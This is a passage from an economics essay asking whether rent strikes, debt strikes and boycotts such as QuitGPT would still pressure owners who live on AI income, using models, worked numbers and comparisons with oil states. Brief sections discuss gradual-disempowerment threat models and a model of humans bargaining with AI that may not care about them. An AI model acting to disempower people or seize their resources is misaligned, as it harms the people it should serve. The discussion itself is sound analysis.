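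San Francisco is evidence that AI wealth can end up in land, but it isn't a test of Korinek and Stiglitz's prediction about machines replacing workers, because much of the new demand comes from people with very well-paid jobs. If AI took over those jobs, some of these people would leave, and rents could fall unless their employers' shareholders wanted the flats.

### Who would pay the higher rents?

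Land can become more valuable while tenants become less important to landowners. Song calculates how people divide the fixed good once spending on automated goods has settled. When b equals g, each person's share of the fixed good is the average of their share of the land and their share of purchasing power before land income is counted.

Suppose tenants own no land and have 40% of the purchasing power. They get 20% of the fixed good and pay 12 of the 60 in rent. AI then eliminates most of their wages, leaving them with 10% of the purchasing power, and spending on automated goods falls from 40 to 20. Tenants now get 5% of the fixed good and pay 4 of the 80 in rent. Land income has risen by a third, from 60 to 80, while the rent tenants could withhold has fallen by two-thirds, from 12 to 4. Owners pay the rest to one another or forgo it by using their own land.

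Tenants would crowd into smaller homes, move somewhere cheaper or lose their homes, unless the government paid their rent. San Francisco already plans to spend $27 million to keep about 650 very poor households housed when their federal rent vouchers run out.

Landlords who can replace strikers with better-paying tenants have little reason to settle, and some might prefer to sell the land. The invented 100-flat building is worth about $18 million for its rents, but the owner could get $20 million for the land if it stood on five acres that a data centre company would buy for $4 million an acre. A strike that cut the building's profits would make selling more attractive. Few blocks of flats are on such land today, but more could be if AI companies kept outbidding everyone else for power.

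If Autor and Kausik are right and wages rise, tenants could go on paying most of the rent. Higher rents would then make landlords more dependent on tenants, and a citywide strike would cost owners more than it does now. This is the strongest argument that rent strikes would matter more under advanced AI. It requires that tenants still earn enough to compete for homes, and that enough of them strike at once that landlords can't replace them.

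Tenants in an expensive city can also use their votes. More than two-thirds of San Franciscans rent, according to Mission Local, and eviction notices rose 44% in a year. In October the mayor signed laws on evictions and on faster housebuilding, according to the San Francisco Office of the Mayor's *News from the Office of the Mayor*. A September proposal would stop landlords from evicting anyone who owes less than a month of the federal "fair market rent". If that were $3,000, tenants who withheld only a rent increase of $200 a month, much as Glasgow's strikers withheld theirs in 1915, could continue for more than a year before a landlord could evict them for nonpayment.

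### Why economists want to tax land

Korinek and Stiglitz's remedy is a tax on land. If a government taxes new machines, people build fewer of them, but a land tax doesn't reduce the amount of land. In the example with 300 machines, landowners went from 50 to 100 and workers from 50 to 25. A tax of 40 on land rent, paid out to workers, would leave landowners with 60 and workers with 65, so both would have more than they started with.

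Korinek and Lockwood (2026) argue in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that the case for taxing land grows as labour's share of income falls. Governments now get most of their revenue from work, so separating land income from other capital income has seemed hardly worth the trouble, but it would become much more worthwhile if wages disappeared. They would also consider taxing radio spectrum, satellite orbits and some rare mineral deposits, though a tax on minerals could discourage people from looking for more.

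Korinek and Lockwood still expect consumption taxes to be the main source of revenue for as long as people do most of the consuming. In their model, a consumption tax can do the same job as a tax on land income. A landowner who receives $100 and faces a 25% consumption tax can buy $80 worth of goods and pay $20 in tax. A 20% tax on the land income also leaves $80 to spend. The government would need a matching tax on existing capital to make the two systems fully equivalent. If it couldn't tax consumption enough, Korinek and Lockwood would raise the tax on land until a further increase no longer moved money from richer people to poorer ones.

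To tax land, assessors would have to estimate what each site is worth without its building, and owners would dispute the estimates. Recent buyers would also have a fair complaint. A site that earns $6,000 a year might sell for $100,000. A 50% tax on that income would cut the price to about $50,000, so someone who bought the site a year earlier would lose half their money without having benefited from earlier gains. Taxing only future increases in land value would be fairer to recent buyers but would raise less money at first.

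Politics may be the biggest obstacle. Korinek and Stiglitz leave open whether governments would adopt their policies. Virginia has instead exempted data-centre equipment from sales tax, which saved companies about $1 billion in the 2024 financial year, according to NAHB. The exemption isn't necessarily a mistake, since Korinek and Lockwood advise against taxing productive equipment while people remain the main consumers. But it lets companies bid more for Virginian sites, so some of the benefit has probably gone to the people who sold them the land.

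A land tax would collect income that a rent strike can't withhold. If the $6.3 million acre in Loudoun County earned its owner 6% a year, that would be $378,000. Nobody lives on the site, so there would be no tenants to withhold rent, but a 50% tax on that income would collect $189,000 a year.

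## Does refusing to pay still coerce owners who live on AI output?

If the wealthy came to earn most of their income from data centres like those in Loudoun County, and from the land under them, rent strikes and debt strikes would threaten very little of that income.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that governments and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money through their work and taxes, and because they can threaten those in power by voting or revolting. AI that replaces workers would take away the first reason. Companies would earn their money from AI, governments would tax the companies, and neither would get much back from paying for schools or wages. Landlords could earn more than ever, because AI companies would still need land.

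Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments have served people fairly well mainly because they needed people's work. They expect strikes to weaken as employers turn to AI workers, and boycotts to weaken as consumers' share of spending falls.

Tenants and borrowers withhold money instead of work, so AI could weaken their strikes just by giving owners enough other income, without replacing the strikers.

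### How other income dilutes a strike

Suppose an owner receives $80,000 a year from tenants and borrowers and $20,000 from elsewhere. If a quarter of the payers strike, the owner loses $20,000, or 20% of total income. Now suppose AI income raises the total to $1.6 million while household payments stay at $80,000. The same $20,000 loss would be only 1.25% of the owner's income, and even a strike by every tenant and borrower would cut it by just 5%.

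The richest 1% of Americans probably get only 5 to 10% of their income from households' rent and loan payments, so the average member of this group is already close to the second case. Strikes have still won concessions because some owners depend on these payments far more than the average. AI income would have to reach those owners to weaken strikes much.

Refusing to pay might not coerce owners who live on AI output. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models a country like Britain where foreigners own the AI and collect about an eighth of national output in licence fees. A British landlord with no shares in the AI companies would need the rent as much as before. But in the simulation foreigners also end up owning about 70% of the country's capital. If that included housing, many tenants would eventually have a landlord who lived on AI income.

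The $80,000 example also leaves out the owner's costs. In the invented 100-flat building, a 25% strike withholds $37,500 a month, more than twice the landlord's $18,000 profit. The owner would need a total income of $3 million a month for that loss to be only 1.25% of it.

Labour strikes offer some evidence that other income helps an owner hold out. Rose (1991), in *Are Strikes Less Effective in Conglomerate Firms?*, studied union wage settlements at 15 American manufacturing firms between 1954 and 1988. Conglomerates, which own several kinds of business, had a significant bargaining advantage over striking unions. But they still reached settlements, and the sample was small.

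Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models a similar problem for humanity as a whole. People bargain with AI systems, or with whoever controls them if AI remains a tool. If the other side doesn't care about people, their leverage comes from the output the other side would lose without their cooperation and the damage they could do if talks failed. Both are measured as shares of what AI can produce. People can stay as well off as they were before AI only if the two combined exceed the share of resources needed to keep them that well off.

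Suppose AI could produce 90% as much without people, and people could disrupt another 5% of output. They could then threaten 15% of output, which is enough leverage if they need 10% of resources. Later, AI can produce 99% as much without people, and output has grown sixteenfold while the amount they can disrupt has stayed the same. They can now threaten only about 1.3% of output, 1% by withdrawing their contribution and 0.3% through disruption. AI would also have made resources more productive, so people might need only 3% to live as well as before, but they would have too little leverage to get even that.

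### Would tenants and borrowers still earn anything?

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) shows that owners could stop depending on households even if wages held up, whereas the obsolescence argument often assumes that workers lose their incomes. In the paper's model, AI can do every kind of work with enough computing power, and computing power keeps growing. Machines eventually do all the "bottleneck" work that economic growth requires, such as producing energy and food. People can still do this work alongside them, or do "supplementary" work such as hospitality and crafts, but nobody will pay a worker more than the cost of the computing power that could do the same job.

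Suppose it would take 100 units of computing power to replace everyone's work. If the economy has 100 units, workers get half of all income. If it has 9,900 units, they get 1%, even though their wages haven't fallen. Labour's share of income approaches zero as computing power grows.

Restrepo also proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AI. If they were lower, a group of workers could set up a zone without AI and earn what they used to. Restrepo assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. Workers in such a zone would also need land, and AI companies might outbid them for it. Restrepo thinks this problem is limited because AI would help expand the supply of land and energy, but a tenant in an expensive city has more reason to worry.

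If Restrepo is right, tenants could go on paying $1,500 a month while their landlord's income from computing power grew a hundredfold. They would have money to withhold, but such a landlord would hardly miss it.

The economist Philip Trammell explains how labour's share could instead stay high, in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). People may want some things, such as concerts, partly because other people provide them. His example gives each person K units of machine-made goods and L units of human services, and measures their satisfaction as:

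u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Machine-made goods can provide up to ten times as much satisfaction as human services. But each extra unit adds less than the one before, and prices follow the value of the last unit. If L stays at 1, spending divides like this:

| Machine-made goods per person | Share of spending that goes to human services |
|---|---|
| 2 | 12% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 99% |

Once people have ten units of machine-made goods, another one is worth almost nothing to them, while human performers are as scarce as ever. In such an economy, workers would earn most of the income and landlords would still depend on them.

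Trammell himself thinks labour's share will probably fall. Companies will keep inventing new things for machines to make, so people may not tire of machine-made goods as the formula assumes. Coca-Cola's original drink made up over half of American soda sales in 1940 and makes up less than a fifth today, because rivals kept inventing other drinks. Human services also take time to enjoy, so a concert may have to compete for people's time with far better machine-made entertainment. Some rich people may never run out of uses for machines, especially if they want longer lives or more wealth than their rivals.

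These objections seem strong. Even if the labour share were high, it might not help most tenants, because a few famous performers could earn most of it.

### Who would buy what AI produces?

Consumer spending is about 70% of American GDP, Kulveit and colleagues note. A company that sells an AI tutor to families would depend on that spending directly, and one that sells stock-control software to supermarkets would depend on it indirectly, because the supermarkets need shoppers. Other AI companies may not always need ordinary customers.

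A rent strike doesn't stop anyone from buying what AI produces. A striker who keeps $1,500 in rent has more to spend on an AI tutor. Owners who sell to households need those households to have money. That may lead these owners to support higher wages or public payments, but it doesn't make them need the rent.

Ordinary households also can't spend much more than they receive, so owners' AI income could grow enormously through sales to households only if those households received far more in wages, dividends or public payments. Households could then probably pay higher rents too, and landlords might remain fairly dependent on them. For owners to become very rich while most households stayed poor, AI companies would have to sell mainly to other owners, to one another or to governments.

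*The Intelligence Curse* describes an economy in which owners of AI, land, energy and factories would trade with one another to pursue their own goals, which might include settling Mars, living in luxury or protecting their position. Much of this production could happen without selling to ordinary consumers. This is economically possible because a rocket built for a billionaire counts as output just as a family car does.

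Household savings might matter for longer than household spending. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, ask when automation could pay for its own expansion. If the next stage requires $100 billion of investment and the owners of machines and AI save $80 billion, the other $20 billion has to come from workers' savings. When the owners save the full $100 billion, automation reaches what they call "breakaway" and no longer needs workers' money. This can happen even if the latest automation reduces total output, because that automation may shift enough income to people who save more of it.

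Until breakaway, workers could in theory slow automation by saving less. Refusing to pay rent wouldn't have that effect unless they also kept the money out of banks and pension funds.

### Why a rich owner might still settle

The owner with $1.6 million a year is losing $20,000 to the strike. Agreeing to cut every household's payment by 10% would cost the owner only $8,000 a year, a saving of $12,000. The saving would have been the same when the owner's income was $100,000, so AI income makes the strike easier to endure without reducing its cost.

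But a rich owner can afford to refuse the cut, either on principle or to discourage other tenants. If the owner had ten similar properties, granting one 10% cut might lead to demands for the same cut at all ten, which would cost $80,000 a year. Losing $20,000 in one year to prevent that could be worth it. A poorer owner might want to do the same but run out of money first.

If the strikers instead demanded a tenth of the owner's $1.52 million in other income, agreeing would cost the owner $152,000 a year, more than the owner would lose if every tenant and borrower refused to pay. So a strike that could win new boilers or a modest rent cut couldn't force the owner to share the gains from AI.

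Owners who don't need the rent may also be less eager to evict. Mohseni discusses a similar argument by Matthew Barnett, that an AI which no longer needs people has less reason to harm them, and replies that an AI may still want their land and energy. Likewise, an owner who wants to replace the flats with a data centre would have good reason to evict.

The strikers also need to be hard to replace. In Mohseni's model, if several groups can supply the same thing, competition leaves each of them with no more than it would get without a deal. Tenants compete with everyone else who would like their flats, but those people can't move in while the strikers still live there. If machines could remove 40 striking households in a day, the owner would have little reason to negotiate.

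Even a rich owner can still default on a building's mortgage. In the invented building, a 40% strike leaves the landlord $42,000 short each month, or $504,000 a year. If the $72,000 monthly mortgage payment were all interest at 6% a year, the loan would be $14.4 million, leaving the owner a $3.6 million stake in the $18 million building. The owner could cover the shortfall from AI income for seven years before spending as much as that stake.

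An owner who expected to win within a year would probably keep paying the loan. One who expected a long strike might let the lender take the building, if the loan didn't allow the lender to pursue the owner's other wealth. The strikers would then have to bargain with the lender, a court-appointed manager or a new owner. That change helped the strikers at Independence Towers. But the lender might also be living on AI income, and it could wait out the strike or sell the building empty.

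### What would still make a government act?

Governments gave way in Glasgow, Soweto and the Corinthian campaign even though the withheld money did not force them to. AI could replace workers like those in Glasgow, whose threat to stop munitions work moved ministers, but it wouldn't by itself take away anyone's vote or legal rights. Those votes and rights are the best reason to think tenants would keep some political power after losing most of their financial power. A strike could still publicise bad housing and unite people who would then vote on the issue.

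Kulveit and colleagues think those rights could become less useful. Politicians might rely on AI to draft laws and decide what is practical, leaving voters with less influence over the details. Governments have also depended on police and soldiers, who could refuse orders, and had to avoid angering the people those forces came from. AI could do much of the surveillance and policing instead, and might help a government stop unrest before it had to make concessions.

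None of this would happen automatically. A democratic government could, for example, keep human officers in charge of evictions even if machines were cheaper, but it would have to keep choosing to do so.

### When the state pays the rent

If wages collapsed, many tenants might live on public payments funded by taxes on AI. In a rent strike, they would then be withholding public money from their landlords.

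Suppose each household in the invented building receives $2,500 a month from the government and pays $1,500 in rent. Forty households go on strike, withholding $60,000 a month. The government could send that $60,000 straight to the landlord, as American housing authorities already do with part of many poor tenants' rent, and give each household the remaining $1,000. That would end the landlord's shortfall without evictions. The government could likewise deduct borrowers' loan payments from their benefits.

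The government could also use this power to help the tenants. It could withhold the rent for all 100 flats, $150,000 a month, until the landlord made repairs. The 40 strikers could withhold far less, so tenants would do better to persuade the government than to strike against the landlord.

The government might be easier to persuade on rent levels than on other demands, since it would be paying the rent. If it supported a million households, cutting each rent by $100 a month would save it $1.2 billion a year. Landlords would lobby against the cut, but a government short of money would have its own reason to resist them.

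The government might well be short of money. Wossnig finds that when foreigners own the AI, taxes on company profits, robots and computing largely miss the licence fees that leave the country. A tax on AI revenue earned in the country, or on the fees as they leave, works much better. Without enough tax revenue, a government that promises everyone an income can end up with debts that grow faster than the economy. *The Intelligence Curse* adds that governments may hesitate to tax AI companies for fear of falling behind other countries.

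Kulveit and colleagues argue that a government funded by taxes needs its citizens to work and cooperate, but one that instead hands out income from AI gains economic power over the people who receive it. A tenant who angers such a government could lose both the flat and the money to rent another.

### The comparison with oil states

Drago and Laine compare this future to rentier states, which live largely on income from oil or other natural resources and have less need to tax their people. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI use, makes the same comparison and says most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty.

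That does not describe Oman well. Drago and Laine quote research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog that compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014, and both had long-serving autocratic rulers. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share oil money when they face a credible threat of revolt.

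Researchers disagree about whether oil keeps autocrats in power. *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross 2013) reviews the research and concludes that the evidence for this is robust. But *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo 2011) had argued that earlier researchers mistook other differences between countries for effects of oil. Haber and Menaldo found no general tendency for resources to prevent democracy, using records going back to 1800 and allowing for lasting differences between countries. By their count, resources had helped or made no difference to 45 of the 53 states that relied on them.

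Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that the relationship between oil and democracy had changed. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries, and oil made little difference to whether those countries became democracies. Then governments took over the industry. After 1980, countries without much oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers, and at five times the rate of the largest producers. Andersen and Ross also point out that Haber and Menaldo's 53 states need a comparison group. Many of those states became slightly more democratic, but countries without oil made larger gains.

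Andersen and Ross's explanation fits the timing well, though critics attribute much of the pattern to events particular to the Middle East and North Africa. In a later version of the review, Ross (2018) acknowledges considerable disagreement about how resource wealth causes the problems. There is some evidence that a government with its own income can more easily ignore its people.

The comparison with oil states is less useful for predicting what would happen to established democracies. Norway gets about 30% of its government revenue from oil and remains one of the world's strongest democracies. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. That is encouraging for tenants in countries where voters already have power.

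AI could still be worse than oil, because oil states need people as soldiers and officials and have to plan for the day the oil runs out. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would work against a government with AI surveillance and cheap armed drones. Even if it did, they expect the government could withdraw its concessions once the danger had passed.

### When refusing to pay would still work

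| Situation | Pressure from withheld rent | What could still help the tenants |
|---|---|---|
| Owner lives on rent and has a mortgage | Strong | The owner may run out of money |
| Owner lives on AI income, tenants are hard to replace | Enough for modest demands | Settling may cost less than holding out |
| Owner lives on AI income, richer tenants are waiting | Almost none | Eviction rules, publicity and votes |
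| Government pays the landlord directly | None | Persuading the government to withhold payment |
| Government pays and has nothing to fear from voters or unrest | None | Goodwill |

Automated collection already threatens debt strikes more than rent strikes, and debt strikes would probably lose their force sooner and depend even more on legal defences and sympathetic governments.

Tenants and borrowers who expect their leverage to shrink have a reason to use it early. Mohseni argues that promises about the future are best secured while people can still put pressure on the other side, because promises made later will reflect that side's greater power. A one-year rent cut would do little for tenants whose landlord was about to become much richer. A law that limited evictions or required the government to consult tenants before paying their landlord could last longer, but only if courts and officials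 kept enforcing it.

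## Can boycotts of AI products replace the refusal to pay rent and debt?

Tenants whose landlord lives on AI income could try to reduce that income by refusing to buy what AI companies sell. Several campaigns asked people to do this in 2026. The best known, QuitGPT, urged people to cancel ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. It got a lot of publicity but probably cost OpenAI well under 1% of its revenue.

### What a boycotter risks and withholds

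Cancelling a $20 monthly ChatGPT subscription is legal and much safer than withholding rent, but it costs the owner far less. It would take more than six years of cancelled payments to match one month's rent of $1,500. The subscriber also loses the chatbot, whereas a rent striker continues to live in her flat.

Some users would find it hard to boycott an AI product. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examines the protests that followed OpenAI's decision to retire GPT-4o, an older model. Some protesters had built their work around the model, while others thought of it as a companion and grieved for it.

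Most people can switch to another chatbot, which makes a boycott easier to join. The Guardian's *Quit ChatGPT* argues that the great boycotts succeeded because anyone could buy a different coffee or beer. But the money then goes to a rival. Farrant reports in *'Cancel ChatGPT'* that QuitGPT recommends Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, as well as smaller, more private services. An investor with shares in OpenAI, Google and Anthropic might lose almost nothing.

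Like the boycotted car dealer in Long's comparison, an AI company that is short of computing power can serve other customers with the capacity that boycotters free up.

People also pay for AI without choosing it. AI already runs inside search engines, email, banking, maps and phones, according to KESQ's *Is it actually possible to boycott AI in 2026?* (2026), an article supplied by a marketing firm. Google cuts off its search engine for schools that turn off its AI tools. *Google staff push back on cutting off Search for schools* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 540 Google employees signed a union petition against this.

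### How QuitGPT grew

QuitGPT began in January 2026, after records showed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a political fund that supports Donald Trump. Organisers also objected that Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the federal immigration police, screened job applicants with a tool built on an OpenAI model, according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*.

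The campaign grew fastest after a dispute over military AI. In late February Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, and within hours OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon. QuitGPT said the deal would allow mass surveillance and weapons that kill without human oversight. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the Pentagon had shown "a deep respect for safety".

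The organisers told *Raving Against the Machine* that they would continue the boycott until OpenAI's executives stopped donating to Trump and to the technology industry's political funds, and the company refused to let anyone use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. According to *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026), the organisers were still campaigning in June and put out a new statement after reports that OpenAI had confidentially filed to go public.

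### Pledges, uninstalls and lost subscribers

The organisers first reported that about 17,000 people had cancelled or promised to. By early March they claimed 2.5 million, but FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* explains that this included people who had only shared news of the boycott on social media. Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026) reported in June that 700,000 people had pledged to cancel. Futurism had reported the same number of "supporters" in February, so the June figure may be the old one relabelled.

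Alberto reports in *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* that Americans deleted the ChatGPT app almost four times as often as usual after the Pentagon deal. That is a large increase, but the usual number of deletions is unknown. Most ChatGPT users don't pay, and subscribers who delete the app still have to cancel their subscriptions separately to stop paying.

If all 700,000 people had cancelled $20-a-month subscriptions, OpenAI would have lost $168 million a year, or about 0.34% of the roughly $50 billion in annualised revenue reported for the company in November 2026. This is a high estimate, because many of those who pledged may never have paid. If only 5% of the 700,000 had been paying, the share Alberto assumes for users in general, the loss would have been $8.4 million a year.

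Alberto also considers a larger boycott, in which ten million users leave, 5% of whom had been paying. OpenAI would lose $10 million a month, which over a year is 0.4% of the $30 billion it was aiming to earn in 2026. In the hypothetical 100-flat building, a strike by 12% of tenants wipes out the profit. For OpenAI to lose 12% of its revenue, 25 million people would have to cancel, about half of the 50 million paying subscribers Alberto counts.

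Even the real losses are hard to attribute to the boycott. According to Attack of the Fanboy, Alfred Stephen, a software developer in Singapore, was already annoyed by ChatGPT's coding and rambling answers when he learned of Brockman's donation and cancelled. ChatGPT's share of the American market for mobile chatbot apps had already fallen from 69.1% to 45.3% in the year to January 2026, before most people had heard of QuitGPT.

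Claude clearly gained from the dispute, rising from outside the top 100 to first place in Apple's American app store. But some of its new users may have come because they admired Anthropic's refusal, without giving up ChatGPT. One in five chatbot users now has more than one chatbot app. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from just over $20 billion in late 2025 to about $50 billion, though it might have grown a little faster without the boycott.

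### Two broader boycotts

Resist and Unsubscribe, a campaign that began in February 2026, had a much longer list of targets. It asked people to cancel subscriptions to companies it thought had outsized influence over the economy and the president, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. A second list covered companies that do business with the immigration police. The campaign endorsed QuitGPT, so someone who followed both might leave ChatGPT for Gemini while cancelling their other Google subscriptions. The organisers wanted to boycott Instagram too, but said they needed it to spread the message.

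The campaign publishes its own calculation of its impact, including the stock-market value it thinks companies lost. This can make a small boycott look large. If investors value a company at ten times its yearly revenue, one cancelled $240-a-year subscription counts as $2,400 of lost value. That estimate is reasonable if the customer never returns, but much too high if she resubscribes within a few months.

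The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus went further still on 9 September 2026, in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus, 2026). An Anthropic researcher had just put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Marcus doubts that AI will cause extinction but fears catastrophes such as AI-generated pathogens or attacks on infrastructure. He would lift the boycott once companies could make AI reliable enough to trust. He anticipated the objection that China would continue anyway, and answered that the United States should make a deal with China.

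Boycotters can't make that deal, though they might show politicians that voters want one. Marcus's target is also harder to avoid than QuitGPT's. He doesn't object to older forms of AI such as search engines and route planners, but companies now build generative AI into many of those services. Following his advice strictly might mean giving up ordinary web search.

By December 2026 there seemed to be no independent count of the people who had joined either boycott, and no clear sign of either boycott in the companies' revenue. In November, Marcus (2026) argued in *The great Generative AI unraveling* that AI companies were in financial trouble, and pointed to their high costs and intense competition.

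### Who pays OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI depends on individual subscribers far more than Anthropic does. According to Alberto, it had 35 million of them in early 2026. If each paid $20 a month, they would pay $8.4 billion a year in total, around 40% of OpenAI's revenue at the time. The true share could be quite different, because some plans cost less than $20 and others much more.

Anthropic sells mainly to businesses. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, put business customers at 80% of Anthropic's revenue in June, with more than 1,000 of them each paying over $1 million a year. A customer paying $1 million a year brings in as much revenue as about 4,167 people with $20 monthly subscriptions. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* cites a forecast that only 5.4% of American internet users will use Claude in 2026, compared with 36.6% for ChatGPT.

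| Customers | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Perhaps 40% of revenue in early 2026 | At most about 20% |
| Businesses | Probably most of the rest | About 80% |
| Governments | No public figure | Probably small |

Governments seem to supply little of the money directly. The Pentagon contract that Anthropic risked losing in February was worth $200 million. Even if the Pentagon had paid it all in one year, that would have been 1% of Anthropic's annualised revenue at the time.

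Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) points out that the two companies also count revenue slightly differently. If a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud provider that keeps $20, Anthropic counts $100 as revenue and $20 as an expense. OpenAI would count only $80 on some similar sales. The same boycott would therefore look slightly larger as a share of OpenAI's revenue.

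### Pressure from businesses, governments and investors

An employee who persuades a company to drop an AI supplier can do more damage to the supplier than thousands of people acting alone. But companies usually want the productivity, and those that cancel are often trying to save money. The Information reported data from the payments company Ramp showing that some businesses were dropping chatbot subscriptions, possibly for free alternatives, while their spending on direct access to AI models kept rising.

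The US government has tried to boycott an AI company. In February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued, and courts have so far disagreed about whether the Pentagon's decision was lawful. In October Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could harm its reputation and lead customers to delay or forgo purchases (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

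According to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026), companies routinely include warnings about government policy in a prospectus, so Anthropic's warning isn't evidence that many customers had left. Its revenue still grew by about 45% between the second and third quarters, to $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). If an order from the president didn't stop Anthropic's growth, a consumer boycott is unlikely to.

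Investors may be a better target. Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, about twelve years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. It has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion, which would cover a sixth of those commitments. The rest must come from future customers, lenders or shareholders. Anthropic therefore needs investors to keep believing it will grow, though it has enough cash to get through a few months of bad publicity.

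Suppose an AI company is worth $1 trillion. If publicity about a boycott lowered its value by 0.1%, its owners would lose $1 billion on paper, six times the revenue the company would lose in a year from 700,000 cancelled subscriptions. But share prices often move by more than that in a day for other reasons, so organisers could rarely prove they had caused the fall.

New shareholders may not be able to change Anthropic's policies either. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by its seven founders has 50.1% of the vote on most matters, and a separate trust elects a majority of the board. Unhappy investors could make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money by selling their shares or refusing to buy more, but they couldn't outvote the founders.

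### When boycotts have worked

Research on earlier boycotts also suggests that lost sales matter less than reputation. The sociologist Brayden King studied boycotts of American companies that major newspapers covered between 1990 and 2005. He found that companies were more likely to give way when a boycott got more media attention and when their reputation had already been declining. His sample left out boycotts that those newspapers didn't cover, so boycotts in general probably succeed less often than the ones he studied.

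On King's account, QuitGPT was right to seek publicity, and Pentagon contracts and political donations gave reporters something to write about. But bad publicity is more likely to win small concessions, and QuitGPT demanded large ones. OpenAI would have had to limit its work for a powerful customer, and Brockman would have had to stop funding politicians who could help the company.

Tesla, Elon Musk's electric car company, faced a much more damaging consumer backlash in 2025. Protesters picketed its showrooms over Musk's work for the Trump administration, and in the first quarter the company delivered 13% fewer cars than a year earlier. But Tesla was also refitting its factories for a new version of its best-selling model, and Chinese manufacturers were taking customers with cheaper cars.

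Kenneth Gillingham and three other Yale economists tried to separate these causes by comparing sales in American counties with more and fewer Democratic voters. They estimated that Tesla would have sold 67 to 83% more cars in the United States between October 2022 and April 2025 if Musk had stayed out of politics. Their method accounts fairly well for factory closures, because those affected buyers of both parties, but it can't distinguish people who joined a boycott from people who simply came to dislike Musk. Rival makers of electric cars also gained sales, so part of the money moved from one set of shareholders to another.

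In April 2025 Musk said he would spend less time on government work, which was close to what the protesters wanted, but his temporary appointment was about to reach its legal limit anyway. Tesla was also unusually vulnerable to a boycott because people associated its cars with one man. A buyer who chose another brand might withhold $40,000 from Tesla, while a ChatGPT subscriber would have to go without the service for more than 160 years to withhold as much from its owner.

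### If households bought little of what AI produces

For now, a boycott can embarrass an AI company, move customers to its rivals and perhaps win a modest policy change. It can't make AI owners as a group share their income with tenants or borrowers, because most people who leave one AI company pay another instead.

The share of AI companies' revenue that comes from households could rise or fall, which would change how much a boycott hurts them. Suppose households provide 40% of a company's revenue and a quarter of them stop buying. The company loses 10% of its revenue, which would alarm investors. If AI companies instead sold mainly to one another and to other wealthy owners, households might provide only 2%, and the same boycott would cost the company 0.5%. Bad publicity would probably matter less too, since business customers worry about their suppliers' reputations partly because they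 don't want to lose their own shoppers.

Households would then have more leverage as tenants, who occupy flats the owner may want back, than as customers, who can withhold only $20 a month.
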